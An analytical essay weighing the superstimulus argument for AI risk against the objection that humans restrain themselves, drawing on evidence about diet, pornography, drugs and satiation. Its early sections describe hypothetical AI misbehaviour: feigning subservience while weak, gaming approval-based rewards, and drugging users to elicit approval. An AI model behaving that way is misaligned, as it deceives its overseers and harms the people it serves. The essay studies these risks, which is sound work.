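# Satiation, competing drives and reflective endorsement as limits on the pursuit of superstimuli

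## The superstimulus argument and the objection from human restraint

A superstimulus is something that triggers a drive more strongly than anything in the environment that shaped the drive. A drive is a motive that pushes toward one kind of thing, such as sweetness, company or a high score. Birds' eggs are a common example. In the wild, almost anything that looks like an egg is an egg, and larger eggs take more of the parent's resources to make, so it benefits a bird to guard egg-like things and favor the larger ones. But according to the blog post *Beware Superstimulus* (2013), birds in a laboratory will protect a large fake egg over a small real one.

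People manufacture superstimuli for themselves. Humans evolved a liking for sweet things when sugar was scarce, and any grocery now sells things sweeter than fruit. One example is sucralose, an artificial sweetener sold as Splenda, which García-Cáceres and Tschöp, writing in eLife, put at 600 times sweeter than table sugar. A diet soda needs only a trace, so nobody drinks it at full strength. Sucralose turns up in arguments about AI mainly because it delivers the taste of sugar without the energy that made a taste for sugar useful in the first place.

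In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that superhuman AI built with present methods will kill everyone. They use sucralose to compare AI training with evolution. Each process has a training target, meaning whatever it selects or rewards for. Evolution's target is reproductive success, and AI training's target is the behavior developers intend. Early humans who sought out energy-rich food were likelier to survive, but evolution gave their descendants an enjoyment of sugar, and those descendants eventually invented a sugar substitute that provides no energy. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), training might similarly leave an AI with an odd internal preference, which the AI, given enough control over its surroundings,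 might satisfy best through something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. In his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes the book's suggestion that an AI may act subservient while it is weak and later invent "its own sucralose version of subservience".

Most people, though, do not live on diet soda. They like sweet things and can buy nearly unlimited amounts of them, but they stop at some point. Whether this should change expectations about AI depends on which step of the superstimulus argument it bears on.

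### The argument in premises

1. A shaping process selects or rewards behavior that serves its training target. It does not install the target itself as a motive.
2. The drives it does install are proxies. They push toward things that went along with the target in the environment where the shaping took place.
3. A creature that grows more intelligent, or acquires better technology, gains options which that environment never contained.
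4. Given enough options, the ones that satisfy a proxy drive best lie far from the training target.
5. A creature with the power to choose takes the options that satisfy its drives best.
6. Therefore an AI trained by present methods, once it is capable enough, will bring about things far from what its developers intended.

The case for the first two premises is mostly about what a blind process can easily find. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, starts with squirrels. A compulsion to hoard nuts was enough to get them through the winter. Storing nuts as part of a plan to survive and mate in spring would have required a brain with concepts of winter, eating and mating, and squirrels had to survive winters long before such a brain was available. Taste evolved the same way. Connecting the taste of sugar to an existing reward system was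 far simpler than making people want nutrition itself, which would have required selection to find genes for a concept of health, more genes for knowledge of which flavors signal healthy food, and still more to connect that knowledge to appetite. Sweetness was a proxy for nutrition, which was itself a proxy for reproduction.

A drive of this kind can be very narrow. Yudkowsky and Soares mention studies in which beavers plugged holes when they heard running water but ignored visible leaks that the experimenters had silenced.

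Gradient descent, the standard method of training AI, works differently from evolution. It adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model a little at a time, in whatever direction improves the model's score. But like evolution, it reinforces whatever happens to work. On another page of the supplement, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might prefer smooth arm movements, bright colors, or approving looks from the owner, and most likely it has a jumble of these preferences. Any such mixture produces a red barn, so training doesn't favor one over another. Sometimes the training data also leave the target ambiguous. A chatbot that earns reward when users approve of its answers gets the same reward for helping people as for getting people to say that it helped.

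The two premises about new options explain why good behavior in training would be weak evidence of good motives. Soares gives two examples in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking. An observer of early humans would have seen them eating fairly healthily and might, at most, have noticed some excessive enthusiasm for honeycomb. The gap between liking tasty food and eating well became obvious only after people invented Oreos and Doritos. Likewise, early humans would have reproduced successfully whether they cared about reproducing or about other things that happen to lead to children. These two motives lead to different behavior once contraceptives and sperm banks exist. People could now have hundreds of biological children by donating, but there is no great rush to do so.

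The fifth premise matters most for what follows. Having a drive does not by itself determine how far a creature will pursue it, and which option is "best" depends on whether we consider one drive or all of them. Extreme sweetness would presumably best satisfy a person's taste for sweetness considered alone, but the same person also wants to sleep, keep their teeth and see their friends, so the best option overall may include only one biscuit.

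Harm is not part of the conclusion, either. To get from strange outcomes to human extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI's projects will use up land, energy and matter that people need. They hold that an AI may want all of these resources if it has even one preference that more resources can always satisfy a little better.

### The objection in premises

Restraint here means pursuing a superstimulus less than one could, for whatever reason. The fullest published version of the objection from human restraint is probably *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by dvd, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong. The reviewer, whose background is in academic social science and national security, was persuaded that AI systems will have strange desires that nobody can predict, but could not find a reason to think those desires would be boundless. The reviewer points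 out that humans did not end up with a boundless desire for sucralose, and that nobody is starving or failing to reproduce because they are too busy eating it.

The explanation, according to dvd, is that people want many things at once. A millionaire will take $20 and will gladly take a billion, so in some sense their appetite for money has no end. But the same millionaire will not sell sex on the streets at night for $20, because that would interfere with everything else they want. With many drives and diminishing returns to each, dvd writes, "no one ever really acts like a maximizer", meaning an agent that seeks the best outcome it can reach. In another example, dvd would happily kill the mosquitoes in a yard and knows which pesticide would work, but doesn't use it because the spray would also kill butterflies and fireflies.

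This covers competing drives well and diminishing returns in passing. It hardly touches people's judgments about their own desires, beyond the remark that even the smartest people agonize over what they really want. For that part of the objection the best description comes, a little oddly, from Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* they describe people who ask themselves whether they have the right values and who try to change feelings they think are wrong, and elsewhere in the supplement they grant that what people know about nutrition sometimes overrides what they crave. They take no comfort from this where AI is concerned, because a mind reflects with the values it already has. So the complete objection is put together from more than one writer. In the same form as the argument it opposes, it goes like this:

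1. People have proxy drives, and technology has supplied superstimuli for many of them.
2. Most people do not pursue these superstimuli anywhere near as far as they could.
3. Three limits explain this restraint. One is satiation, the fall in the value of more of something as one gets it. Another is competition between drives that draw on the same time, effort or resources, so that serving one costs another. The last is reflective endorsement, which means approving of one's own desire after considering it, as distinct from merely having it; people often withhold that approval from a craving and act accordingly.
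4. A trained AI may have limits like these.
5. Therefore the fact that an AI has proxy drives and a great many options does not show that it will pursue superstimuli without restraint.

The claim about most people is compatible with there being many addicts. The claim about what explains restraint is easier to challenge than it looks, because the objection depends on the limits being largely internal to the person. Price, law, scarcity and the disapproval of neighbors also keep people from overindulging, and if those were the main causes, human moderation would be little evidence of how an AI powerful enough to ignore prices and laws would behave.

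The objection also needs a reason to expect these limits in an AI. Here the objector can draw on Yudkowsky and Soares's own view that training will produce many tangled drives, which is the condition under which drives get in each other's way. The word "may" in the fourth premise leaves open whether they would do so in an AI. The conclusion is only that the superstimulus argument has a gap at its fifth premise, and someone could accept this while still thinking that AI is very dangerous.

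Hanson objects to the book for a different reason. He thinks its reasoning proves too much, since it would apply to any descendants, including human ones, whose values had changed through selection or training. This objection would hold even if humans showed no restraint.

### Three things a limit might do

A limit on the pursuit of a superstimulus might cap how far the pursuit goes, bring behavior back to the training target, or keep the pursuit from harming others. These effects are easy to confuse because they tend to occur together in a moderate and decent person, but a limit can cap the pursuit without doing either of the other two.

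Someone who enjoys diet soda but stops after two cans has limited their intake without getting any closer to what evolution selected for, such as nourishment or children. They may eat potato chips or play a video game instead, which serve other proxies. Even a drinker who stops for the sake of health is unlikely to want health as a means to more descendants. The number of cans that leaves a person content depends on thirst, taste and boredom, and nothing ties it to the number that would be best for reproduction.

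One complication, pointed out by the reviewer dvd, is that evolution's target was never calories. In a rich country sugar makes people obese, which is bad for health and fertility, so dvd suggests that sucralose works like a patch that steers people back toward evolution's target. This may well be right if the target is reproduction, but it looks wrong if the target is nourishment. Either way, the improvement comes from swapping one sweetener for another, which is independent of capping consumption. Someone could switch to sucralose and drink it by the gallon, or keep eating sugar but stop at one doughnut a day.

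Ordinary sugar better illustrates harm to others. Suppose that everyone were content with one dessert a day. The sugar would still have to grow somewhere, and if cane fields replaced a forest, its animals would lose their home even though people's appetites were moderate. If people were satisfied with less, the fields would be smaller, but how much less would spare the forest depends on how many people there are and how much other land is free. Neither affects when a person has had enough. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, where they note that people destroy chimpanzee habitat because they want land and wood, though hardly any of them wish the chimpanzees ill.

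A pursuit can also be harmless to others even when nothing limits it. A person who sipped sucralose-sweetened drinks all day would not endanger other people. Where a limit does protect others, it may do so by luck. The mosquitoes in dvd's yard survive because they share it with butterflies, a balance the reviewer calls a coincidence.

The same distinctions apply to an AI. AI Frontiers describes a system that developers train by rewarding it when people express approval, and that later finds it can get more approval by drugging people until they express happiness. If the system had a cap and sought no more than ten thousand ecstatic users, it would still drug ten thousand people and be far from helpful. A limit that returned it to its training target would make it stop drugging people and answer questions properly. A limit that only kept it from hurting anyone might leave it playing itself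 recordings of applause, which would be commercially disastrous for its developers but wouldn't threaten anyone's life.

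## How many people overindulge when sweetness, drugs and pornography are easy to get

The objection from human restraint depends on the claim that most people pursue superstimuli far less than they could. People can stop well short of that limit and still harm their health. A man who weighs 150 kilograms has eaten more than is good for him, but he has left uneaten most of the food he could have afforded. The superstimulus argument would lead us to expect something closer to a person who spends every spare hour and dollar on doughnuts. For each stimulus, we therefore need to know how many people take enough to harm themselves, and how much even heavy users take compared with what they could get.

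The useful evidence of restraint comes from people who could have had a great deal and took less. Someone who has never come across heroin has not held back from it, and counting that person as restrained would make people look more moderate than they are.

### Food

In rich countries nearly everyone can afford more food than they need. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, tested how people eat when they have such a surplus. They housed ten men and ten women for 28 days in a research ward at the US National Institutes of Health. The participants got two weeks of ultra-processed food, meaning industrial products made mostly from cheap ingredients and additives, and two weeks of unprocessed food, in random order. The researchers matched the meals on the two menus for calories, sugar, fat, sodium and fiber, and told the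 participants to eat as much or as little as they wanted. Each person was offered an average of about 5,400 calories of meals and snacks a day, roughly twice what they needed.

People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost the same amount on the unprocessed one.

On the ultra-processed diet, participants ate an average of about 2,960 calories a day and left 45% of the available calories uneaten. They burned about 2,530 a day, so they overate by roughly a sixth. Their intake also fell by about 25 calories each day over the two weeks.

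The trial is slightly awkward evidence for both sides, because the extra eating doesn't look much like the pursuit of a stronger stimulus. Participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant and ate almost the same amount of sugar on each, 93 grams a day on the ultra-processed diet and 97 on the other. But they ate the ultra-processed meals faster. Hall and colleagues suggest that because soft food is easy to chew and swallow, people may eat more of it before their bodies signal fullness. Excluding drinks, the ultra-processed food also had about 85% more energy per gram.

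Later trials have given mixed results. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a reanalysis of the same data, emphasizes that people ate less on the unprocessed diet than they otherwise might have. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, a 2026 review, points out that the foods in the American trial differed in more than processing (ravioli on one menu, baked cod on the other). It also describes a Japanese trial in which nine overweight or obese men ate 813.5 calories a day more on ultra-processed food, though each diet lasted only a week. But *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* describes an experiment with 43 young men living at home in which energy intake did not differ significantly between the diets, although the researchers could not objectively check what the men ate.

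*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025) reports what may be the most informative of the later trials, which took place in England. The trial enrolled 55 overweight or obese adults who already got at least half their calories from ultra-processed food. They spent eight weeks on a minimally processed diet and eight weeks on an ultra-processed one, eating as much as they liked. Both diets followed the British government's advice on healthy eating. People lost weight on both, about 2.1% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.1% on the ultra-processed one. So free access to ultra-processed food does not by itself make people gain weight. Whether they gain weight seems to depend on which ultra-processed foods they have, although people may also eat more carefully when they know scientists are watching.

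Outside trials, small calorie surpluses add up over years. The World Health Organization estimated that 43% of the world's adults were overweight in 2022 and 16% were obese. In the United States, 40.3% of adults were obese in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's survey of 2021 to 2023. Appetite-reducing drugs may have lowered that share since then.

Most people in rich countries eat more than is good for their health, so healthy eating is a bad example for the objection to rely on. But the objection needs only the claim that people stop far short of what they could eat, and that claim is well supported. A surplus of a sixth is enough to make a population fat over time, but it is tiny compared with what people would eat if their appetites were unlimited and food were plentiful.

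### Pornography

Pornography is in some ways a cleaner test, since nobody needs it to live and anyone with a phone can get an endless supply free. Most people with such access have tried it. *Is sexual attraction and place of origin a moderator of sex* found that 94.7% of men and 74.6% of women in a representative sample of young adults in Spain had ever used pornography.

The broadest figures on pornography overuse come from the International Sex Survey, which 82,243 people in 42 countries completed online in 2021 and 2022. *Problematic pornography use across countries, genders, and sexual orientations* (Bőthe, Nagy and colleagues) defines problematic use as persistent, repetitive use that a person cannot control and that comes with clinically significant distress and impairment, such as losing a job. The definition excludes distress due entirely to moral disapproval, which matters because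 people who think pornography is wrong may call themselves addicts while using very little.

Estimates of how many people have the problem depend heavily on the questionnaire. In total, 3.2% of participants were at risk on an 18-item scale, 9.8% on its six-item version and 16.6% on a five-item screening test. The 18-item scale covers the most ground, including withdrawal, failed attempts to quit and conflict with other people. The screening test covers only craving and loss of control and is meant to catch every possible case, so it raises more false alarms. Men score much higher than women on all three. On the 18-item scale, 6.3% of men and 0.7% of women were at risk, compared with 28.9% and 7.0% on the screening test.

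Bőthe and colleagues also asked how often people used pornography and for how long. Among participants below the threshold on the 18-item scale, the median answers were two or three times a month and 15 minutes a session, or about 40 minutes a month. Those above the threshold, the at-risk group, typically reported four or five 30-minute sessions a week. That is a little over two hours a week, less time than many people spend watching football. Multiplying medians is crude, and the average session in the at-risk group was longer, about 44 minutes, because some people reported far more than the rest. Answers ranged up to 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours, per session, so a few people may come close to the maximum possible.

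The survey is limited because its participants were volunteers, 74% had been to college or university, and people may understate habits that embarrass them. But the true numbers would have to be many times higher for most users to look like maximizers. Money and supply explain very little of the moderation here, though privacy and a partner's disapproval may explain some. Of the three stimuli, pornography best supports the objection.

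Restricting access seems to reduce the number of people who use pornography more than it reduces problematic use among those who do. *Pornography use, demographic and sexual health characteristics among university students*, a 2022 survey of 450 students in Iran, where pornography is illegal, found that 39.6% had used it in the past year. Problematic users made up 9.5% of the whole sample, or about a quarter of users. This survey used a different scale from those in the international survey, so the results are only loosely comparable. China also bans pornography, yet 9.6% of Chinese participants in the international survey were at risk of problematic use on the longest scale, compared with 1.0% in Italy. Bőthe and colleagues speculate that people in more conservative cultures may be readier to see their own use as a problem. People who get around a ban may also be keener on pornography than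 average to begin with.

### Drugs

An estimated 331 million people used drugs in 2024, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). That is 6.2% of people aged 15 to 64, excluding users of only alcohol or tobacco. Chloé Carpentier, the research chief who presented the figures at the United Nations (2026), said 63 million people had drug use disorders, or about one user in five. Some of the increase over the past decade reflects better data.

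Most of the other 94% have never had a cheap and reliable supply of cocaine or heroin, so they are not evidence of restraint. Even legal opioids are out of reach for much of the world. *Half a Million Dead, One in Twelve Treated* (Anderson, 2026) reports that West and Central Africa have 25 standard daily doses of pharmaceutical opioids available per million people, compared with nearly 18,000 in high-income countries.

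Data on people who have tried a drug are more informative. *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, 2011) used a large American survey to estimate how many users of four drugs become dependent. Dependence is a psychiatric diagnosis that requires several symptoms together, such as withdrawal, a need for larger doses and failed attempts to cut down. The reference site Drug Policy Facts quotes the estimates.

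| Drug | Users in the sample | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some point in life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15,918 | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Alcohol | 28,907 | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cocaine | 2,259 | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Cannabis | 7,389 | 5.9% | 8.9% |

Over the first ten years, nearly the same share of nicotine and cocaine users become dependent. After that, the share rises by only another six percentage points for cocaine, while most nicotine dependence develops later than ten years. A plausible reason is that smokers carry on for decades and most cocaine users stop. Someone who appears to have a habit under control after ten years may not have it under control after thirty. The interviews date from the early 2000s, before fentanyl became widespread and cannabis reached its present strength, so today's risks could be higher.

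Nicotine users are about three times as likely as cocaine users to become dependent at some point, even though cocaine is known for its euphoria and few people would call a cigarette the greatest pleasure of their lives. How strongly a stimulus triggers a drive on one occasion is evidently a poor guide to how often people will come back to it.

The best-known evidence on heroin comes from the Vietnam War, when American soldiers could buy a cheap, very pure form of the drug. The US government commissioned the sociologist Lee Robins to follow them up. According to *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (2016), 34% of the soldiers used heroin in Vietnam and 20% had symptoms of dependence. In their first year home, 10% tried heroin but only 1% became addicted again. At least 19 out of 20 soldiers who had been dependent in Vietnam therefore did not relapse into addiction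 that year.

This result counts against the idea that trying heroin leads to lifelong addiction. People often cite it as evidence that addiction is less powerful than its reputation suggests, but nearly everything about the soldiers' situation had changed. Heroin at home was more expensive and harder to find, and they were no longer at war. The army tested soldiers' urine before departure, and those who tested positive had to go through detoxification, which delayed their return by two weeks. The history blog Points credits the low relapse rate to treatment on demand, including methadone, along with peer support, long-term medical care and distance from the people and places that trigger drug use.

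The soldiers' behavior while they were still in Vietnam gets less attention and is less reassuring. Two thirds of them never used heroin although it was cheap and close by, which looks like restraint. But about six in ten of those who used it had symptoms of dependence, which developed within a tour of duty. That rate is far higher than the lifetime figure for American cocaine users. A war zone is not a typical setting, so the rate may overstate how many users would become dependent where heroin was cheap elsewhere.

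### Price, access and law

When drugs become easier to get, more people use them and more people are harmed. Anderson traces North America's opioid epidemic, which killed nearly a million people in the first two decades of this century, to easy access to the prescription painkiller OxyContin. Many of those who died would presumably never have sought heroin. Fentanyl came next, which is about 50 times stronger than heroin and cheaper to make and to buy. In 2024 American deaths involving fentanyls fell by more than a third. Anderson attributes this partly to shrinking supply, and also to wider access to an overdose antidote and more treatment.

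Price also affects how much people use legal drugs. The World Health Organization's rule of thumb is that a tax that raises the price of tobacco by 10% reduces consumption by about 4% in rich countries and 5% in poorer ones. Tobacco still kills around 8 million people a year and alcohol 2.6 million, while illegal drugs kill about half a million.

The law can also lead people to switch drugs. After the Assad government fell in late 2024, Syria's new authorities shut down laboratories that made captagon, an amphetamine popular in the Gulf, and the price of a tablet in Lebanon more than doubled. Anderson reports that methamphetamine use has become established among former captagon users in Saudi Arabia. Heroin users could make a similar switch. Heroin's price doubled in 12 major markets in the two years after the Taliban banned opium growing in Afghanistan, and the United Nations Office on Drugs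 and Crime worries that synthetic opioids will replace it. A person who switches from captagon to methamphetamine because captagon costs too much has not shown the kind of restraint that would support the objection.

It is harder to say how much the threat of punishment deters people from using drugs. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* estimates that 5.9 million people had formal contact with the criminal justice system over drug offences in 2024, about two thirds of them for use or possession. That is fewer than one for every fifty users, but the risk may still deter people from starting.

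Some changes in drug use don't follow price or law. Cannabis use among adolescents has been falling for several years in some high-income countries. Carpentier said the reasons were unclear, but mentioned that young people spend more time online and less time with friends in the evening, that cannabis now competes with many other products, and that more adolescents think it is harmful.

The premise holds unevenly for drugs. Alcohol supports it best, because American adults can buy it cheaply almost anywhere and more than three quarters of drinkers never become dependent. Nicotine is sold in many of the same shops, but two thirds of its users become dependent, so easy access alone can't explain either figure. Most people who try cannabis or cocaine also avoid dependence, although cocaine's price and illegality are probably part of the reason. The evidence for restraint is weakest for heroin.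 Few people anywhere have had a cheap supply of it, and most of the soldiers in Vietnam who had one and used it developed symptoms of dependence. Even so, about nine in ten of the veterans who tried heroin again at home had not become addicted again by the end of the first year.

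## How satiation works in animals and people

In the feeding trial at the US National Institutes of Health, people left nearly half of their food uneaten, although it was free and nobody told them to stop. The most likely reason is satiation, meaning that each bite made the next one worth a little less. Nutrition researchers often use "satiation" more narrowly, for the process that ends a meal, and use "satiety" for the fullness that delays the next meal.

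### Tolerance and disgust

Satiation is easy to confuse with tolerance, because both make the same dose less effective. But satiation from dinner has mostly worn off by breakfast, while tolerance builds up over days or weeks and tends to make people take more. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a warning signal. On the first day the alcohol lowered their body temperature, but over eight days this effect gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, because their bodies had learned to counteract the drug in advance. A drinker whose body does this needs more alcohol for the same effect.

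Berridge (1991), in *Modulation of Taste Affect by Hunger, Caloric Satiety, and Sensory-Specific Satiety*, tested whether a full rat comes to dislike sugar or just likes it less. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when something tastes good, and they gape and shake their heads when it tastes bad. Berridge infused sweet solutions into rats' mouths and counted these reactions on slow-motion video. Rats that had just eaten as much cereal as they wanted showed fewer signs of pleasure than usual, and so did rats given sweetened milk directly into the stomach. Signs of aversion did not increase in either case, even when the sugar contained bitter quinine. So satiation can make a food less appealing without making it disgusting.

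Boredom resembles satiation too, but it depends on what else there is to do.

### How a meal ends

The signals that end a meal begin in the mouth and nose and continue down the digestive tract. Food stretches the stomach, and nerves signal this to the brain. When food reaches the intestine, cells there release hormones that reduce appetite, including cholecystokinin, peptide YY and GLP-1 (glucagon-like peptide 1), which also slows stomach emptying. Ghrelin, a hormone that promotes hunger, falls after a meal. Leptin, which comes mainly from fat tissue, reflects the body's energy reserves over a longer period. Many of these signals take time to build up, which is why eating speed matters.

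Long before most of a meal's calories reach the blood, the food being eaten becomes less pleasant compared with foods that haven't been eaten. This is called sensory-specific satiety. In *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man*, Rolls, Rolls and colleagues (1981) asked 32 students to taste eight foods, including chicken, chocolate and bread, and to rate each from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). Each student then ate one of the foods until satisfied and rated all eight again two minutes later. The rating of the eaten food dropped by an average of 0.97 points, compared with 0.27 for the others. The one exception was roast beef, which students still liked after eating their fill.

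In a second experiment, Rolls and colleagues gave 24 students a lunch of either sausages or cheese on crackers, and then an unexpected second course. Students who got the same food again ate 1,394 kilojoules of it (about 330 calories). Those who got the other food ate 2,937 kilojoules (about 700 calories), so the first course had clearly not made them full in general.

Eaten food becomes less pleasant so quickly that absorbed nutrients are an unlikely cause. *The time course of sensory specific satiety* found the largest decline two minutes after eating, with some recovery over the next hour for the best-liked food. In *Sensory-specific satiety is affected more by volume than by energy content*, 36 women drank a milk-based drink on three days. Doubling the volume made the drink less pleasant afterwards, but doubling the energy in the same volume had no additional effect. A larger drink also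 stretches the stomach more, so this result doesn't show that taste alone is responsible.

The usual explanation for sensory-specific satiety is habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. *Sensory specific satiety* (Wilkinson and Brunstrom, 2016) tested whether conscious thought also contributes by varying whether people expected to have other foods after the meal, and found no contribution. Barbara Rolls still thinks habituation doesn't fully explain the effect. In an interview, *Barbara Rolls and Sensory Specific Satiety and Variety* (Hetherington, 2020), she points out that patients with anorexia showed the greatest drop in pleasantness although they ate very little, while patients with bulimia showed a weak one.

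Sensory-specific satiety limits how much people eat of one food far better than it limits how much they eat in total. Rolls suggests that it evolved because it pushes animals toward a varied diet. Rats given crackers, cookies and chocolate along with their ordinary chow ate more than rats given chow and only one of these, and they kept doing so for seven weeks. People can get around this limit fairly easily in a supermarket that sells forty kinds of biscuit. But differences in the strength of sensory-specific satiety may not explain who becomes obese. *Savoring Satiety* notes that most studies have found it neither weaker nor stronger in people with obesity.

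Pleasure also depends on what the body needs. The physiologist Michel Cabanac named this effect alliesthesia, from Greek words for changed sensation. *On the state-dependent nature of odor perception* describes an experiment in which people who had been fasting kept rating the smell of orange syrup as pleasant for an hour. When the same people drank 100 grams of glucose dissolved in water, their ratings fell steeply over the same period, even though they had not been eating the syrup. Cabanac and colleagues also found that glucose made sugar solutions less pleasant but did not change the pleasantness of salt solutions. Some later experiments failed to find the effect in people, but Berridge counts many successful replications. Berridge's own rats responded to milk that they had never tasted.

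Frankham, Gosselin and Cabanac (2005), in *Diet induced weight loss accelerates onset of negative alliesthesia in obese women*, measured how long it takes for a sweet taste to stop being pleasant. Ten obese women who had fasted overnight ate a caramel, or drank a small amount of a sweet vanilla liquid, every three minutes. After each one they marked how pleasant it was on a line, with zero for indifference. All of them enjoyed it at first. On average their pleasure reached zero after 21.9 minutes, or about eight sweets, and half of them had quit in displeasure by 33 minutes. Unlike Berridge's rats, they ended up disliking the taste, perhaps because they kept eating after they had stopped enjoying it. Sensory-specific satiety probably also contributed, since they had the same sweet every time.

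Three months into a weight-loss program, when the women had lost about 5% of their weight, they became indifferent to the sweetness after only 16.2 minutes. Earlier studies, however, had found that people below their usual weight keep enjoying sweetness for longer. Frankham and colleagues suggest that this diet lowered the weight that the women's bodies defend, but this is uncertain because the study had ten participants and no comparison group.

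An animal's behavior does not always change when its preferences do. When the psychologist P. T. Young offered rats sugar and a concentrated protein, they normally chose sugar. A diet short of protein can shift this preference. But according to SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, a rat with an established habit may keep choosing sugar, and the new preference appears only when the experimenter sets up a new situation.

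### Reward as distance from a set point

Keramati and Gutkin put the dependence of reward on need into a formula. They describe the state of the body at a given time as a list of numbers, H = (h₁, h₂, …, h_N), which might stand for blood glucose, temperature, water and so on. Each variable has a set point, h*ᵢ, where the body functions best. The distance of the body from its set point is

D(H) = (Σᵢ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

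where n and m are constants that control how quickly large deviations become serious. If eating or drinking something changes the body's state by K, its reward is the reduction in distance:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose someone is 400 calories short of the set point, every other variable is where it should be, and a helping of pasta supplies 200 calories. If we count in hundreds of calories and take n = 4 and m = 2, the distance is the square of that one deviation.

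| Helping | Deviation before | Deviation after | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 short | 2 short | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Second | 2 short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Third | 0 | 2 over | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The second helping contains as much food as the first but gives a third of the reward, because the person is less hungry. The third takes them past the set point and is punishing. A fourth would reduce the total reward by another 12.

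The diner in this example will stop after two helpings even if they single-mindedly maximize reward and there is a ton of pasta in the kitchen. The limit is in the reward itself, so it doesn't depend on the diner being weak or lazy in pursuing reward.

In the model, an animal can't collect unlimited reward by repeatedly starving itself and then eating, because moving away from the set point loses exactly as much reward as returning to it gains. If the animal also gives less weight to rewards the further they are in the future, the cycle produces a net loss, since the loss comes before the gain. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, with any such discounting, the behavior that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set point over time. Without discounting, the proof fails, because only the starting and final states would matter and an animal would have no reason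 to avoid a dangerous detour between them.

Under the formula, one need can also reduce the reward from meeting another. If the person in the example were as thirsty as they were hungry, with a deviation of 4 on both variables, the first helping would reduce the distance from about 22.6 to 16.5, for a reward of about 6 instead of 12. This fits the observation that hunger inhibits sexual behavior in animals.

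Keramati and Gutkin chose the form of the equation partly to reproduce familiar behavior, so its fit to that behavior is only modest evidence for it. The equation is also much easier to apply to water, salt or heat than to pornography or money, for which nobody has identified a variable with a set point. Satiation might be weaker for those or work quite differently.

An animal can't wait for digestion before deciding whether a food was worth eating. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that it estimates K from taste and smell and calculates the reward from that estimate, while the state of the body changes by the true K. They use this to explain an experiment with thirsty animals that could peck a key for water. The animals learned to peck when the water came by mouth, but showed no interest in a key that delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach. On their account, this is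 because the animals learned what to seek from taste. When animals received some water by each route, when they stopped depended only on the total, because all of the water changed the state of the body.

### Stimuli that get around the brake

If seeking and stopping depend on different signals, a stimulus that supplies only the signal for seeking might never satisfy. Electrical stimulation of the brain comes closest to such a stimulus. James Olds and Peter Milner discovered its rewarding effect in the early 1950s, partly by accident. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), they meant to implant an electrode in a rat's midbrain, but Olds was new to the surgery and the electrode ended up in the forebrain. The rat then kept returning to whichever part of the table it had been on when Olds switched on the current. In 1954 they reported that rats would press a bar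 to stimulate their own brains.

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, measured how long such rats would keep going. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a deep brain region that helps regulate hunger and thirst, pressed a pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours. It then slept, woke up and resumed at the same rate. Other rats stimulated themselves around 5,000 times an hour in daily one-hour sessions for months, with no sign of losing interest. Rats also crossed a floor that shocked their feet to reach the pedal, and put up with far more pain than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would endure to reach food. *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model* recommends electrical reward for experiments partly because the animals never get full.

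Olds also found brain areas where rats became satiated with electrical stimulation. A rat with an electrode in the septal area of the forebrain pressed about 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day. When it had access all day, it pressed only about 1,000 times in 24 hours. Whether a direct electrical reward satiates therefore depends on which cells it excites.

Bodily needs could still strengthen the desire for stimulation. At one level of current, a rat pressed about three times as often when hungry as when full. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reported that going without food often had a large effect at electrode sites where stimulation also made rats eat. But pressing the pedal provides no food, so the rat stays hungry. In the homeostatic model, the rat registers a reward even though the true K is zero.

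In later experiments, rats that had to choose between the pedal and food chose the pedal and starved. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* summarizes these studies and disputes the conclusion people drew from them. In its own experiment, rats received continuous stimulation for up to six weeks in the medial forebrain bundle, which also supports self-stimulation. They lost weight at first, but their weight stabilized within one to three weeks and then rose. This shows that rats can tolerate continuous stimulation, but it doesn't contradict the earlier finding about what rats choose, because the experimenters controlled the stimulation and the rats never had to give up a meal to get it.

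A rat's frantic lever pressing doesn't establish that it feels intense pleasure. Berridge notes that stimulating the lateral hypothalamus can make rats eat more without showing more signs of pleasure.

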